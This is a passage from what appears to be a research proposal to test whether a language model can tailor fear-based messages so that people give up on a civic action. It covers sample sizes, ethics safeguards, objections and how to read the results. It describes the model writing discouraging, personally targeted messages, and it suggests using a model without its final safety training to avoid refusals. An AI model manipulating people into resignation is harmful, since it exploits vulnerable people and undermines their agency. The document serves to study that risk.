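The doubling assumes that tailoring has no effect when the threat is mild. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the likely size of an interaction depends on its shape.

| Extra fall with vivid messages | Extra fall with mild messages | Interaction | People per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | None | 5 points | 2,950 |
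| 5 points | 1.5 points | 3.5 points | 6,000 |
| 5 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 11,800 |
| 5 points | A 5-point rise instead | 10 points | 740 |

The case in which fear only doubles the effect of tailoring (the third row) seems quite plausible, but few teams could recruit enough people to test it. Andrew Gelman shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such a study does find a significant interaction, its estimate averages more than three times the true size.

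Simpler questions need fewer participants. To compare vivid with mild generic messages, researchers can average over the three kinds of efficacy content, a standard approach described in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*. That gives 4,410 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of just under 3 points. But the average could hide fear helping encouraged people and discouraging the others, so the researchers should also report the six rates separately.

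The full study needs about 23,600 people: 2,950 in each of the four tailored arms and 1,470 in each of the other eight. Hackenburg's team paid about £12 an hour, so half an hour per person would cost around £140,000, excluding screening. A sensible first step would be to run only the neutral conversation and the three vivid, discouraging ones written by the model. Those four arms would take 5,880 people and expose fewer participants to discouragement.

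### Ethics as a limit on the design

Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they substituted minor apparent losses. A Google DeepMind ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. A study that tries to discourage people needs at least that much oversight, though its safeguards make the results less realistic.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Cost in realism |
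|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes threat | The danger is to trees, and the team pays for new ones to make up for lost statements | People may feel little fear, and may give up a minor cause more easily than protection for their home |
| Informed consent | Volunteers learn beforehand that the chatbot may be one-sided or discouraging | People are more on their guard than in ordinary use |
| Screening | The team leaves out people with signs of severe depression or hopelessness | Those who may be easiest to discourage are missing |
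| True claims only | Staff check messages for false claims and personal insults | A malicious persuader could lie |
| Stopping rules | A conversation ends if the person is distressed, and an independent monitor can halt an arm if hopelessness rises past a set limit | The most powerful conversations may end early |
| Prompt debrief | The team explains everything once Thursday's deadline has passed | Nobody can measure how long the discouragement would have lasted |
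| Follow-up | The team repeats the efficacy questions two weeks later and contacts anyone still discouraged | The answers show how well the debrief worked, not what would have happened without it |

A wholly invented threat would be safer than a real one, but participants in a three-day study could look it up. Akbulut's team prevented participants from looking up its invented charities by not letting them leave the browser window, which would not work over three days. Participants also couldn't arrive already worried about an invented danger. An invented threat would suit a single-session pilot, in which people first learn about the danger and form a plan.

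Telling people afterwards that the chatbot tried to discourage them is probably not enough. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political adverts matched to people's personalities, and the adverts kept their persuasive advantage. So a debrief should correct the specific beliefs the chatbot attacked by supplying the facts it left out and giving examples of statements that worked, and should ask the efficacy questions again. Akbulut's team used a video, written information and a compulsory quiz, which would also work here.

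The team should offer participants a bonus for completing the debrief and telephone those who don't. The charity would also accept late recordings for another week, so nobody loses the chance to take part because of the experiment.

### Objections

**Participants may guess what the researchers want.** Some might skip the recording to help. The truly and falsely tailored messages have the same apparent aim, so this should lower both rates about equally. But guessing would distort the comparison if people noticed the tailoring, and they sometimes do. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people were 3 percentage points more likely to identify a correctly targeted message as AI-written than an untargeted one. The researchers should ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and check whether those who guessed correctly behaved differently.

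**Ten minutes is too short.** A chatbot that someone uses every day has many more chances to discourage them, and it can respond freely instead of following a script. A null result would therefore be weak evidence about longer use or better models. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept a similar limit on their finding that targeting added nothing. But longer exposure isn't always more powerful, as the eight-week experiment on basic income showed. If the short test shows an effect, a reasonable next step would be to test free conversations over several sessions.

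**Refusals may hide what a model can do.** Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards weakened their model's performance on health. In this protocol, the model writes its messages before the computer assigns anyone to a tailored arm, so researchers can count refusals and exclude the affected pairs before assignment. Removing people after assignment would be a mistake, because the model may refuse most often when a profile suggests the person is fragile. Judges who don't know the arms should also check whether each message attacks the reader's reasons for hope, since a model may comply only partly. Testing a version without the final safety training would also reduce refusals.

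**The results may not apply in other countries.** In the Google DeepMind experiments, rates of belief change or action differed in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. People's confidence in their council probably varies at least as much between countries. Repeating the four main arms in each country is feasible, but testing whether fear and tailoring interact differently in two countries is much harder, because detecting a 5-point difference in the interaction would take about 47,000 people in total.

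**Publishing the material could help someone discourage real campaigners.** Hackenburg's team released its code, data and materials so others could check the work. For this study, it would be better to publish the design, the questionnaires and the results for each arm, but share the tailored messages only with vetted researchers. The most sensitive finding would be which attack works best on which kind of person. The study can show that a model can discourage people without publishing that finding, though withholding it makes the results harder to verify.

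### How to read the results

The researchers should publish their planned comparisons before collecting data. In the table, "below" means lower by too much to attribute to chance, and "level" means the researchers have ruled out any difference larger than a margin they set beforehand. Rows refer to the vivid messages unless they mention mild ones.

| Who records a statement | What people believe and feel | Interpretation |
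|---|---|---|
| True tailoring below false, generic and neutral, with a larger true–false gap for vivid messages than mild ones | Threat holds, efficacy drops most under true tailoring | The model can fit fear to people so that they resign |
| True tailoring below false, generic and neutral, with a similar gap for mild messages | Threat holds, efficacy drops most under true tailoring | The model can tailor discouragement, and fear adds little |
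| True, false and generic level with each other and below neutral | Threat holds, efficacy drops | The model causes resignation, but tailoring adds little or nothing |
| True and generic level with each other and below false | Any pattern | Badly fitting messages are weak, and tailoring has no advantage over a generic message |
| True below false but level with neutral | Any pattern | True tailoring discouraged nobody on balance, and false tailoring may have prompted people to act |
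| True below false and neutral | Threat falls | Denial is more likely than resignation |
| True below false and neutral | Threat and efficacy hold, while anger or avoidance rises | Reactance or avoidance is more likely than resignation |
| True below false and neutral | No change in beliefs or feelings | The cause is unknown, and could be tiredness or reluctance to make the effort |
| All arms level | Threat holds, efficacy drops | People became more fatalistic but acted anyway |
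| No clear difference between arms | Efficacy does not drop | The messages were too weak to test the theory, or the model complied half-heartedly |
| The model's generic messages level with the human-written ones | Any pattern | A skilled person can do the same, so any added danger comes from the model's low cost and wide reach |
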